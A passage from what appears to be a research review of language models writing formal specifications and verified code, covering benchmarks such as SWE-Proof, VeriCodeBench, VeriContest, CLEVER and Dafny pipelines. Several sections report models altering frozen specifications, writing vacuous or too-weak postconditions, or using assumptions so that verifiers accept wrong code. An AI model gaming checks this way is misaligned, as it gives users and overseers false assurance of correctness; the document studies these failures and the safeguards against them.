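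This is only weak evidence against writing specifications first, because most of the broken tasks failed due to implementation problems. In seven, the planner suggested a library function that the coder used without importing. In five, the coder made mistakes implementing the suggested algorithm. Only three failures resemble specification errors. In two of them the planner invented edge cases, and in the third it "corrected" a deliberately misspelled variable name, which changed the function's interface. A postcondition does not prescribe a library or an algorithm, so it would avoid many of the other problems. The planner and the coder were also different models, whereas a self-written specification comes from the model that writes the code.

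In another of Miller's experiments, closer to specification writing, the larger model expanded each request with examples, types and edge cases before reviewing the code. This raised the review score on HumanEval+ from 87.8% to 88.4%, a gain of one task. On MBPP+, whose 378 tasks have much shorter descriptions, the score stayed at 69.8%. Shorter descriptions leave more unstated, so expanding them should have helped most there if the model could fill the gaps by itself. The lack of improvement is consistent with the information argument.

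### Self-written specifications for real software issues

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. These tasks are real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The model works as an agent that can read the repository, run commands and edit files before submitting a patch. A patch counts as resolving the issue if it passes tests that the agent never sees.

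The agents used three verifiers: Nagini, which checks Python code with type annotations; Velvet, a language built inside Lean for code with ordinary loops and assignments; and Lean itself. None of these can handle a whole repository, so the agents write a specification and a verified version of only the functions that matter, with axioms (stated assumptions) about the other functions they call. The agents write the actual patch separately.

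For comparison, the researchers gave some agents a reference specification that another AI agent had written with access to the correct patch and the hidden tests. Each reference specification had to pass a series of checks, including a check that the original faulty code did not meet it.

The table gives the share of issues resolved, judged only by the hidden tests.

| What the agent had | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
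|---|---|---|---|
| The issue only (no verifier) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| The issue and its own specification | 85.6% | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| The place to edit only (no verifier; mean of four runs) | 92.3% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| The place to edit and its own specification | 92.4% | 92.2% | 89.8% |
| A reference specification, which also reveals the place to edit | 96.2% | 94.0% | 95.2% |

Writing its own specification did not help the agent. Ma and colleagues repeated the Nagini comparison four times. The agent averaged 84.8% with a self-written specification and 85.05% without one, even though it processed more than twice as much input with the specification, about 438,000 tokens per issue instead of 200,000.

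The agent chose its own order of work, so the experiment only partly tests writing the specification first. In a version of the Nagini setting that required the proof, only 24.1% of runs had a verified specification and implementation before the first edit to the repository. In the other runs, the agent may have used the specification to check a repair it had already begun.

#### The help from knowing where to edit

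A reference specification reveals which functions need changing, and that alone helps a lot. In the main results of *SWE-Proof*, agents that knew only the location scored 88.2%. Agents that also wrote their own specification appear to do better, scoring 89.6% to 92.0% even on a stricter measure that also required a proof and a match between the verified code and the patch.

The 88.2% figure is probably a mistake. The paper's appendix lists four runs with the location only, at 91.4%, 93.0%, 91.8% and 93.0%, and identifies the first as the one in the main results. The apparent gain from a self-written specification disappears when the baseline is the average of these runs, 92.3%. The correction also reduces the benefit of a reference specification over the location alone, from 6.9 points in the main text to about 4 in the repeated Nagini runs.

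Those 4 points are evidence that good specifications help, but not that self-written ones do. The reference specifications drew on the correct patch and the hidden tests, so they contained information that the issue lacked. Supplied conditions also helped in Newcomb's *A Study of Preconditions and Postconditions as Design Constraints*, which gave six models design constraints for classes they had to write. The models' first attempts were more accurate with the constraints, and weaker models improved the most.

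#### Faults that the tests miss

Hidden tests don't catch every fault, so a specification might improve code in ways that the resolution rate doesn't show. Ma and colleagues had a model search for inputs on which the unaided agent's patches behaved differently from the correct patch. When they counted only patches that also passed this audit, the success rate across all 500 issues fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. This means that 31.5% of the patches that had passed the tests failed the audit.

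The researchers ran the same audit on agents that first wrote their requirements in EARS, a structured format for ordinary language. These agents resolved 84.2% of issues according to the tests and 57.2% after the audit, almost the same as the unaided agents. Writing the requirements down first did not reduce the hidden faults. The researchers did not audit patches whose accompanying code a verifier had accepted, so the study has no equivalent result for formal specifications.

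A reference document in the same EARS format raised the scores to 97.8% on the tests and 80.0% after the audit. On the tests, it did at least as well as the formal reference specifications. The benefit seems to come mainly from the information in the document and much less from formal notation.

#### Larger issues

Writing a specification first made results worse on larger tasks. Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment on 242 issues from SWE-bench Pro, whose fixes change about nine functions on average, compared with two in SWE-bench Verified.

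| What the agent had | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| The issue only | 61.2% |
| The issue and its own formal specification | 49.2–50.8% |
| The place to edit only | 61.2% |
| A formal reference specification | 55.8–59.9% |
| A reference document in ordinary language | 73.1% |

Self-written formal specifications lowered scores by 10 to 12 points, and even the formal reference specifications did not help. Ma and colleagues suggest that a formal specification of the core behaviour draws the agent's attention away from the rest of the change. This explanation fits the narrow coverage of the reference specifications for Nagini, which averaged only 1.2 functions per issue. It also fits the success of the ordinary-language documents, which can describe behaviour that is hard to express in a verifier's language. The scores come from single runs, but self-written specifications lowered them with all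 three verifiers.

### What was wrong with the specifications

To find out why self-written specifications did not help, Ma and colleagues asked the agent for a specification and a verified implementation, but no patch. Three language models then audited each specification against the five requirements below. The auditors could test candidate programs with the verifier and check the axioms against the real functions. A specification passed if a majority accepted it on all five requirements.

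| Requirement | Failed, Nagini | Failed, Velvet | Failed, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The axioms about other functions are true | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| No precondition is too narrow | 5.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| No postcondition is too strict | 11.2% | 12.4% | 15.6% |
| No postcondition is too weak | 5.6% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| The specification is faithful | 52.2% | 38.0% | 37.2% |
| **Passed all five** | **46.0%** | **60.0%** | **61.4%** |

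The specifications failed mainly on faithfulness, the requirement that a specification cover all the behaviour the issue calls for. The other requirements apply only to the functions a specification includes, so a specification can meet them and still omit a function that the issue affects.

Even a tiny fix can need a complicated specification. In one Django issue, deleting an object from the database left its old identifier in memory. The fix is one line that clears the identifier. But the program must clear the right attribute, wait until the deletion has succeeded, and still report the correct number of deleted objects. A specification that required only an empty identifier would accept code that got any of these wrong.

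Success also varied from run to run. Over four attempts with Nagini, the agent wrote an acceptable specification every time for 24% of issues and never for 28%. For the remaining 49%, some attempts passed and others failed.

The researchers then audited the specifications from the earlier experiment, in which the agent also wrote a patch. The auditors did not see the patch or its test results. Averaged over the three verifiers, 92.3% of specifications from unresolved issues failed the audit, compared with 50.5% of those from resolved ones. In the Nagini runs, the agent left the issue unresolved 22.3% of the time when its specification failed the audit and 2.1% of the time when the specification passed.

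A specification that passes such an audit is therefore a good sign that the patch works. But the specification may not have improved the patch, because the agent can get both wrong when an issue is hard. Ma and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the whole link, partly because the audit also rejected many specifications from resolved issues. Difficulty could still explain it, and those rejections also show that the agent often repaired the code correctly without a faithful specification. Asking for a specification made no difference in the direct comparison, which is stronger evidence.

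### When the specification adds information

The clearest gains from writing the specification first come from a setting where the model can discover facts that the request leaves out. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent must rebuild a command-line program from scratch. The agent gets the program's documentation and can run a copy of the program, but it can't read the code.

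In SpecFirst, one agent runs the original program on many inputs and writes a specification of how it behaves, including its error messages and how it handles unusual inputs and combinations of options. The specification is in ordinary language, not a formal contract. A second agent, using the same model, then writes the new program from the documentation and the specification. It can also run the original program if anything is unclear. The baseline is a single agent that explores and codes in whatever order it chooses. The table shows the average share of hidden tests passed.

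| Model | Single agent | Specification first | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% | 7.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.5 (high effort) | 59.0% | 65.1% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.1% | 41.8% | 2.7 |

The gains are statistically significant for all four models and range from 6.9% to 21.3% relative to the baseline. With GPT-5.5, the share of programs that passed at least 90% of their tests rose from 5.5% to 16.5%.

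At least part of this comes from better exploration. The specification agents' trials executed 55% to 58% of the original program's lines, compared with 49% to 55% for the single agents. The specification agents could therefore observe more of the program's behaviour, including behaviour the documentation did not describe, so the argument that a specification adds no information does not apply here.

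Writing the findings down may also have helped by preserving them. In one task, a single GPT-5.5 agent had to rebuild gomplate, a tool for filling in text templates. On its fourth turn, the agent received a full list of gomplate's function groups, but it never mentioned six of them again in its reasoning or commands. The finished program lacked all six, which caused 126 tests to fail. A separate document keeps such details available during a long task, even if the agent could have found them without it.

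The experiment does not separate these benefits from the effect of extra work. Chen, Chang and colleagues argue that more computation alone would not have helped, because the single agents stopped on their own after a median of 22 to 177 of the 1,000 allowed turns, depending on the model. But stopping early does not show that more work would have been useless. A fairer control would make a single agent explore just as thoroughly before coding, without writing a specification.

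## Proving code against the model's own specification

The experiments on writing the specification first mostly judged the code by tests. A verifier can also try to prove that the code meets the model's own specification, and the whole process can then run without a person. The important measures are how often the verifier accepts the code and how often an accepted program's specification covers the whole request.

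### The process, with the specification frozen

Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, tested the process under a fixed protocol:

1. The model reads the request and the function's signature and writes a specification.
2. The system saves the specification and freezes it, so no later step may change it.
3. The model writes the code and the proof aids, with the specification in its prompt.
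4. The verifier accepts the program, or reports what went wrong, such as a syntax error, an unproved goal or a timeout.
5. After a failure, the model may change the code and the proof aids. The verifier then tries again, until it accepts the program or the attempts run out.

One Java task was to find the smallest element of an array. The first loop invariant required that some earlier position hold the smallest value so far. The verifier, OpenJML, could not prove that each pass through the loop preserved this invariant. The model then added a variable that stores the position of the smallest value. The new invariant refers to that position directly, and the proof succeeded with the specification unchanged.

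Freezing matters because there are two ways to mend a failed proof: fixing the code or demanding less of it. Suppose a program for the maximum of a non-empty list starts its running maximum at 0 instead of at the first element. For [−3, −1] it returns 0, which is not in the list, so the proof fails. Starting at the first element fixes the bug. With suitable invariants, either of these changes to the specification would also make the proof succeed:

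- deleting the clause that the result is in the list, which leaves the postcondition too weak;
- adding a precondition that the list contains a number of at least 0, which makes the precondition too narrow.

The program would still be wrong for [−3, −1], but the verifier would accept it.

Models change specifications that they should leave alone. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) gave models a correct specification and correct code for problems in *VeriContest*, a benchmark of 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust, and asked only for the proof aids. GPT-5.5 altered the specification or the code in 36.0% of its failed attempts, or about 31% of all its attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 29.0% of its failed attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 26.0%. The figures do not separate changes that weakened the specification from harmless ones, and the benchmark rejects both.

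An instruction in the prompt is therefore a poor safeguard. For Java and Python, Qian and colleagues' system puts the saved specification back into the program after every generation and repair. For Rust, it rebuilds the specification from the saved clauses, and for C, it passes the saved text to every later prompt.

### What freezing costs

A frozen specification can be wrong, and then no change to the code will help. One of Qian and colleagues' C tasks adds the number stored at pointer *b* to the number stored at pointer *a*. A more detailed specification also required the number at *b* to stay the same, but it allowed both pointers to refer to the same place in memory. When they do, the single number stored there must both double and stay the same, which is impossible unless it is 0, so no program can meet the specification on every allowed input. A precondition that the pointers refer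 to different places would solve the problem, but the model cannot add it after the freeze.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a larger project. An early policy froze the specifications an agent had written for internal parts of the code. One run stopped with 47 proofs missing, at least two of which were impossible because the frozen specifications were false. The revised policy let the agent correct internal specifications but kept the executable code and the public contracts fixed. This loses little safety, because users rely on the public contracts and the internal specifications work much like proof aids.

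Another compromise is to allow only repairs that preserve the meaning. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model may repair a specification that does not compile. If the only version that compiles would be weaker, the model must return the specification unchanged and mark it as having no faithful repair. The instructions name some less obvious kinds of weakening, such as restricting a "for all" clause to a range that the problem does not mention, but the model has to recognise these cases itself.

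VeriGen-C, the system presented in *From Natural Language to Verified C* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), writes C code first and then a specification for it, and may revise both after a failed proof. Because repeated revision can weaken the specification, a final check compares it with the request and rejects it if too little of the request is left. VeriGen-C succeeded on 44.5%, 80.0% and 58.7% of the tasks in three benchmarks. But some of these successes could have incomplete specifications, because the final check requires only some substantial content from the request rather than all of it.

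### VeriCodeBench

Qian and colleagues' benchmark, VeriCodeBench, has 400 tasks, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. The verifiers are Frama-C, OpenJML, Verus and Nagini, respectively. The researchers tested DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi-K2.7-Code, Qwen3.6-plus and Claude Sonnet 5.

Each task has a hidden list of clauses that a specification should contain, and an automatic check tests whether the model's specification covers each one. A task counts as a full success only if the verifier accepts the program and the specification covers every clause on the list.

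With direct generation, the model writes one specification and one program and doesn't repair either. The verifier accepted 71.0% of these programs, but only 43.9% of all the programs were full successes. (The paper's text gives 44.1%, but its detailed results add up to 703 full successes in 1,600 attempts.) So nearly four in ten verified programs had a specification that left out part of the request.

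| Language | Verified, direct generation | Full successes, direct generation |
|---|---|---|
| C | 56.3% | 16.8% |
| Java | 81.5% | 47.0% |
| Rust | 71.8% | 49.0% |
| Python | 74.5% | 63.0% |

C has by far the lowest rate of full successes. A C specification often has to describe memory as well as results, including which pointers are valid and which locations the function may change. If a short request doesn't mention these details, the benchmark's makers decided what it meant. The score therefore depends partly on whether the model's specification matches their interpretation.

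The score can also be too high. Qian and colleagues count a required precondition as covered if some of the model's preconditions follow from it, and they ignore any others. If the request allows every positive *x*, a specification that requires both *x* > 0 and *x* = 5 would get a full score, although its proof covers only one input. The researchers acknowledge that coverage does not rule out excessive restrictions.

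### CodeNova

Qian and colleagues also built CodeNova, a system that changes both halves of the process.

To write the specification, the model first lists the separate conditions in the request, such as which inputs are valid and what must stay unchanged. It then translates the list into a formal specification, compares the result with the request and the list, and fills any gaps it finds. One Python task was to return *x* if a flag is true and *y* otherwise. The specification written without these steps covered only the first case, while the one written with them covered both.

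To repair the code, the model turns the verifier's error messages into a plan with separate subgoals. It then writes several candidate repairs from the same starting program. One might address all the subgoals, another only one, and another might use a different implementation. The verifier checks the candidates one by one, and the system keeps the first that passes. The specification does not change during this process.

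The table averages the results over the four models and four languages.

| Method | Mean coverage of the request | Verified | Full successes | Full successes among verified programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 71.6% | 71.0% | 43.9% | 62% |
| Direct, with repair | 71.6% | 80.3% | 46.8% | 58% |
| Guided specification | 77.6% | 65.6% | 45.6% | 70% |
| Guided specification, with repair (CodeNova) | 77.6% | 75.7% | 49.1% | 65% |

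CodeNova had the highest rate of full success, at 49.1% overall. With Claude Sonnet 5 it reached 65.5%, compared with 59.8% for direct generation with the same model. CodeNova makes many more model calls than direct generation, so part of its gain may come from trying more often.

#### DeepSeek on C

With direct generation, the verifier accepted 34 of DeepSeek's 100 C programs, and 8 were full successes, meaning they met the full request. Repair raised the number of verified programs to 60, but full successes rose only to 11.

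DeepSeek's C specifications covered 32% of the required clauses on average. Because the specifications were frozen, repair could not change them and could only help the model prove code against what they already required. Of the 60 verified programs, 49 had an incomplete specification.

#### Kimi on Rust

For Kimi on Rust, by contrast, guided specification raised mean coverage from 69.7% to 75.6% but reduced the number of verified programs from 91 to 60. Full successes also fell, from 57 to 43, although a larger share of the verified programs had complete specifications.

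Repair fixed none of the 40 failed programs. When the researchers supplied reference specifications, the same model with the same repair method produced 93 verified programs. The tasks were provable, so the main obstacle was probably how Kimi wrote its new specifications. Some may have been false or malformed as well as more demanding. For example, Verus rejects a postcondition about changeable data unless it specifies whether it means the value before or after the call.

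### Fuller specifications are harder to prove

Code that meets a specification also meets every looser version of it, so a model scored only on proofs can raise its score by writing looser specifications.

Which method looks best depends on the score. Repairing code against the direct specifications has the highest rate of verified programs, at 80.3% compared with CodeNova's 75.7%, but CodeNova has the highest rate of full successes, at 49.1% compared with 46.8%.

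Xie and colleagues give an example in which two models had to write a program that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array, or returns [−1, −1] if it is absent. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct program, but its only postcondition was that the result has two entries. Verus accepted the program, and it passed every test. GPT-5.5's specification required a sorted array as input and valid positions that hold the right number as output. Verus rejected its program because the proof was missing a step for two assertions about the search. A score based on proofs would favour Claude's program, although its proof guarantees almost nothing about the answer.

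This pressure should weaken as models get better at proofs. In VeriContest's experiments, GPT-5.5 proved only 13.82% of the reference programs on the first attempt. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, October 2026) later translated the benchmark's specifications and code into Lean, where Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,007 problems then in the collection. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. Proofs for the hardest group of problems cost about three times as much as those for the easiest.

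Part of this improvement comes from the setup, because the agents could check and revise each proof many times. But when the team gave Claude Opus 5.5 the original Verus task, with up to ten attempts per problem, it proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. For such a model, a fuller specification mainly makes the proof take more work. This holds only if the code meets the specification, as it did for every problem in the collection. Serbanuta and colleagues leave open how well their results apply to specifications written from scratch.

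### Swapping in a reference specification

Qian and colleagues repeated the experiment with reference specifications to see how much the model's own specifications limited its performance. The model still had to write the code and the proof aids.

| Method | Own specification: verified | Own specification: full successes | Reference specification: verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 71.0% | 43.9% | 86.9% |
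| CodeNova | 75.7% | 49.1% | 92.7% |

For CodeNova, the reference specifications raised the share of verified programs by 17.0 points. (The paper's text gives 12.4 points, which matches a comparison with the setting that added only repair.)

The 17 points do not measure how often the models' specifications were wrong, because changing the specification also changes the information the model is given and what has to be proved. A reference specification can make the proof easier, as in a C task that doubles every element of an array. The reference contract explicitly stated that the doubled numbers must fit in memory, and the verifier proved all 14 goals. With the model's own specification, it timed out after proving 12 of 13. A reference specification can also make the proof harder. In two Rust tasks about multiplication, the reference specifications required proof that the result could not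 overflow, which the model's own specifications did not. The programs for the model's own specifications passed, but those for the reference specifications failed.

These effects can cancel out. With direct generation, 91 of Kimi's Rust programs passed the verifier with its own specifications, and 91 passed with the reference ones. Four programs passed only with the reference specification, and four others only with Kimi's. Only 57 of its 91 verified programs were full successes, so the equal totals don't mean that Kimi's specifications were fine.

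A fairer comparison is between the rate of full success with the model's own specifications and the rate of verified programs with reference specifications, since a reference specification is complete by construction. That gap is 43 to 44 points, much more than 17. It does not measure specification error alone, because a reference specification also settles ambiguities in the request.

### From single stages to the whole task

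VeriContest scores each skill separately and also sets an end-to-end task, in which the model writes the specification, code and proof in one attempt. The model succeeds only if its specification matches the reference, its code passes the tests, and Verus accepts the proof against the model's own specification.

If the three stages succeeded or failed independently, the end-to-end rate would be close to the product of their separate success rates. The table compares that product with the actual end-to-end rate for the four models with the highest end-to-end scores.

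| Model | Specification | Code | Proof | Product of the three | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2% | 97.5% | 13.8% | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.6% | 94.1% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.2% | 95.4% | 12.5% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.3% | 93.8% | 13.5% | 2.2% | 3.5% |

The product gives the right order of magnitude, but it wrongly ranks Claude Opus 4.7 ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and underestimates Sonnet 4.6 by more than a third. One likely reason is that easy tasks are often easy at every stage, so successes fall on the same problems more often than chance would predict. GPT-5.5's shortfall is small enough to be chance. All these results come from single attempts without repair. With repair and other differences in budget, *Verified but Vacuous* reports 7.79% for its own system on the benchmark's LeetCode problems.

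One stage can also affect another. When Xie and colleagues added the correct specification to the request, GPT-5.5's success rate at writing code fell from 97.51% to 84.49%, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 95.43% to 80.62%. Models often copied number types that exist only in Verus specifications into the executable code, which then did not compile. They also wrote programs that were too slow, apparently because they turned "for all" clauses directly into loops. Testing models only on writing code from the request does not reveal these errors.

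### What CLEVER's separate stages hide

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) separates the stages further. For each of 161 tasks in Lean, a model must write a specification, prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification, write the code, and prove that the code meets the reference. The last proof uses the reference so that a mistake in the model's specification does not affect the score for code.

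CLEVER checks a model's code against the correct specification even when the model has misread the request. This helps locate a weakness, but it removes the error that matters most in unsupervised use, where the model would prove its code against its own misreading. Ye and colleagues similarly object that CLEVER does not test the full process.

Separate scores also don't show whether a model succeeds at both stages on the same task. In 2025, Claude 3.7 with a proof-search system completed the code stage for 14 tasks and the specification stage for 2. It completed both stages for only one task, adding two integers. Thakur and colleagues found that tasks with manageable specification proofs often had difficult code proofs, and vice versa.

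Current agents do far better. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to solve 59 of CLEVER's 161 tasks by the benchmark's own end-to-end standard. They also found that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's makers accepted every finding. In 34 of the 81 tasks with a flawed reference or helper definition, Claude still proved its code against the reference, so the proofs alone left many of the flaws undetected.

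Even the equivalence proof has a loophole. CLEVER asks for a proof that, for every program *f*,

(*f* meets specification A on all inputs) ⇔ (*f* meets specification B on all inputs)

If no program can meet either specification, both sides are false for every *f*, so the equivalence holds even if A and B are unrelated. Claude proved two such equivalences.

Sosso and colleagues then had the agents prove code against their own specifications, a process that CLEVER leaves out. Over two runs, Claude Opus 4.6 did this for 154 of the 161 tasks. For 151 tasks, the specification was also a defensible reading of the request, according mainly to the agents' own judgement, which the researchers inspected. But Claude could also prove its specification equivalent to the reference for only 60 tasks. The success rate on these simple tasks therefore ranges from 37% to 94%, depending on how one decides that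 a specification is right.

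## Specifications that are met without doing the task

The method below should return the largest number in a list, but it returns the first one:

```
method FindMax(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
  ensures forall x :: x in a ==> x <= m
{
  m := a[0];
}
```

A method that should return the largest element of an array, but always returns the first, gives 3 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. Dafny rejects the method if the specification requires the maximum, because a later element can exceed the first, but accepts the same code if the specification omits that requirement.

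### Ways to satisfy a specification emptily

Each example below keeps the faulty code and changes only the `requires` and `ensures` lines.

#### No postcondition

```
  requires |a| > 0
```

Dafny still proves that the list has a first element and that the method finishes. The proof rules out some crashes, but it guarantees nothing about the result.

#### A postcondition that is always true

```
  requires |a| > 0
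  ensures forall x :: x in a && x > m ==> x >= m
```

This clause holds whatever the method returns, because any number greater than *m* is also at least *m*. It looks like a real requirement because it mentions both the list and the result.

Wang and colleagues checked 7,081 model-written programs that Verus had accepted, and could prove the postcondition always true in about 1.4% of them. With GPT-4o, 12.6% of the outputs from AutoVerus had such a postcondition, compared with 0.4% for StarVerus. The researchers had adapted AutoVerus, originally a tool for writing proofs, to write contracts too. AutoVerus still had a higher acceptance rate than StarVerus, 77.0% against 73.4%, so a training reward based only on acceptance would have favoured it.

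#### A postcondition that is too weak

```
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
```

The clause is correct and belongs in the full specification, but it allows any element of the list.

Models write weak postconditions more often than empty ones. In *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (2024), GPT-4 produced 56 verified programs from a basic prompt, and 15 of them had weak postconditions. When the prompt included retrieved examples, 103 of 114 verified programs had strong postconditions.

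Newer models also write weak postconditions. Agarwal and colleagues describe a task that called for pairs of numbers with no common divisor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition requiring only that the two numbers not both be even, which allows 3 and 6.

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a published benchmark. The method should compute how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. Its only postcondition is that the result is not negative, yet the benchmark had labelled this specification strong. The researchers' tool replaced the whole program with one that always returns 0, and Dafny accepted it, although the right answer for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1 is 462.

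#### A precondition that is too narrow

```
  requires |a| > 0
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |a| ==> a[i] >= a[j]
  ensures m in a
  ensures forall x :: x in a ==> x <= m
```

The postcondition is complete again, but the second precondition allows only lists already sorted from largest to smallest. The first element of such a list is the largest, so the faulty code is correct on every input the precondition allows.

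#### Contradictory preconditions

```
  requires |a| > 0
  requires forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] < a[0]
```

The second line may be an attempt to require that every later element be smaller than the first. But the range starts at position 0, so the first element would also have to be smaller than itself. No list meets this condition. (Starting the range at 1 would remove the contradiction, though the precondition would still be too narrow.)

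If no input can satisfy the precondition, the verifier can prove any postcondition about any code, even that *m* equals *m* + 1. Wang and colleagues found provably impossible preconditions in only about 0.1% of accepted programs.

A contradiction can also enter through another method's contract. The developers of Dafny (2023) give the example of a search method that has a contract but no code yet. Its postcondition places the result strictly between a start and an end position. If a caller passes 0 and 1, no whole number lies between them, so Dafny lets the caller prove anything, including that a search for 43 found 42. The developers warn that such contradictions are easy to write by accident before the code exists.

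#### An assumption in place of a proof

Verification languages let an author assume a statement without proving it. This is useful while a proof is unfinished, or when a program depends on outside code that the verifier cannot examine. But if the statement is false, the verifier may accept a wrong program even when its specification is complete and correct. An assumption that contradicts other known facts makes every later proof succeed, just as contradictory preconditions do.

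### Accepted programs with no postcondition

*Verified but Vacuous* measures how often postconditions are missing in one complete system. It reproduces a pipeline that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula (2025) describe in *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation*. In that pipeline, a model translates a request into Dafny and tells the user in ordinary language how it understands the task. Once the user agrees, the model writes the code and proof, and Dafny compiles the result to Python. The user never sees the Dafny code.

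The reproduction used Claude Opus 4.7 on three collections of Python problems, with ten attempts per problem. It scored each program at three levels:

1. Dafny accepts the program.
2. The program has at least one postcondition.
3. At least one postcondition refers to a function or predicate defined in a separate specification. (A predicate is a function that returns true or false.)

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
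|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Level 1, share of attempts | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Level 2, share of accepted programs | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Level 3, share of accepted programs | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

(The paper's table gives 10.61% for LiveCodeBench at level 2, because it leaves out 26 programs that later failed to compile or run in the test setup.)

#### The binding check

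Level 3 is what the paper calls the ensures-binding gate, or here the binding check. Suppose a method has postconditions E₁, …, Eₙ, and its specification file defines a set of names D. The method passes if

n ≥ 1, and some Eᵢ mentions a name in D.

The check only reads the program's structure and takes less than 10 milliseconds per component. The following version of the maximum task passes it, if the predicate is in the specification file:

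```
predicate IsMax(a: seq<int>, m: int) {
  m in a && forall x :: x in a ==> x <= m
}

method FindMax(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures IsMax(a, m)
```

Without the `ensures` line, the method fails the check. The predicate would still be in the file, but Dafny would no longer have to prove that the method satisfies it.

The check can be wrong in both directions. The full specification at the start of this section would fail because it states its two conditions directly in the method without naming a predicate, even though it is just as strong as `IsMax`. If the body of `IsMax` were `true`, the method would pass, although any result would satisfy the postcondition.

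#### The examples in the prompt

The prompt probably explains much of the result. The examples in the reproduction's prompt were copied from Li and colleagues, and they show a method with no postcondition, followed by tests. Claude mostly produced programs of the same form. Dafny assumes the tests hold during verification and checks them only when the program runs.

The pipeline can also produce real postconditions. In the main example from Li and colleagues, a postcondition requires a fast loop to return the same number as a simple recursive definition. *Verified but Vacuous* attributes the low figures to the choice of metric, not to a defect in the pipeline. But the experiment did not compare different prompts, so it cannot separate the prompt's effect from the model's tendencies.

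#### What the figures mean for verified code

Dafny accepted 99.1% of the HumanEval attempts. Of the accepted programs, 98.1% failed the binding check, but this includes 3.4% whose postcondition referred to no separate specification and may still have been meaningful. These results therefore do not mean that 99% of verified code is empty.

The other 94.7% had no postcondition, so their proofs did not show whether the results were right. The programs were mostly correct, and 94.2% of them passed HumanEval's tests, but verification had added little evidence that they did what the user requested.

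The figures also come from one model and one pipeline. Wang and colleagues, who asked for contracts explicitly, found far fewer empty ones.

### VCG, which enforces the check

*Verified but Vacuous* comes from the team that built Emergence AI's *VCG*, a system that writes programs through Dafny and supplies a machine-checked certificate for each verified component. Its seven agents include separate ones for planning, specifications, code and proofs. In an early internal audit, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed the binding check. VCG now runs the check while it repairs proofs, and all 18,008 verified components in the study passed.

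The researchers then tested whether these programs worked. They used two sets of Rust problems because the Rust version of VCG requires every component to be verified. A fully verified program has also passed the examples in the problem description.

| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest, LeetCode problems |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified programs | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Fully verified, but failed hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

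A specification that is too weak could explain these failures, but so could an error in the translation to Rust, in the code that connects the program to the tests, or in the tests themselves. A correct program can also be too slow. *AxDafny* reports this for another system, which compiled verified Dafny programs to Python and ran them on competition tests. Of 127 verified programs for easy and medium problems, 38 passed. The other 89 failed because they ran out of time or memory, not because they gave a wrong answer. Their specifications described the correct result but set no limit on running time.

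The hidden tests can also miss bad specifications, because they test only the code. Of VCG's 1,545 fully verified programs on VeriContest, 1,316 passed the tests. Only 535 of these also passed the benchmark's checks on the specification, which include Post2Exe, a test of the postcondition on right and wrong results. The other 781 had specifications that did not match the reference closely enough to pass.

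### Postconditions and test failures

The gap in test results between programs with and without postconditions, mentioned earlier, comes from the reproduction of Li and colleagues' pipeline.

| Benchmark | With a postcondition | Without one | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 80.2% | 94.2% | −14.0 |
| LeetCodeDataset | 59.6% | 66.1% | −6.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 53.2% | 62.6% | −9.4 |

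This does not show that writing a postcondition makes the code worse. The model decided when to write one, and it may have done so more often on difficult problems. The share of programs with postconditions was higher on the two benchmarks with lower pass rates. Programs with and without postconditions may also have needed different amounts of repair.

The HumanEval comparison is especially weak because only 86 programs had a postcondition. With ten attempts per problem, those programs could have come from as few as nine problems. To measure the effect of postconditions, an experiment would have to require them in a random half of the attempts at each problem and keep everything else the same.

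### AxDafny's safeguards

AxDafny has a simpler problem to solve, because its benchmark supplies the specification and the model writes only the code and proof. It still has to prevent the model from weakening what it must prove. Each attempt goes through four checks:

1. A program confirms that every original precondition and postcondition is still present.
2. A text filter rejects language features that let the author skip a proof.
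3. Dafny verifies the file.
4. A second language model looks for other ways of cheating.

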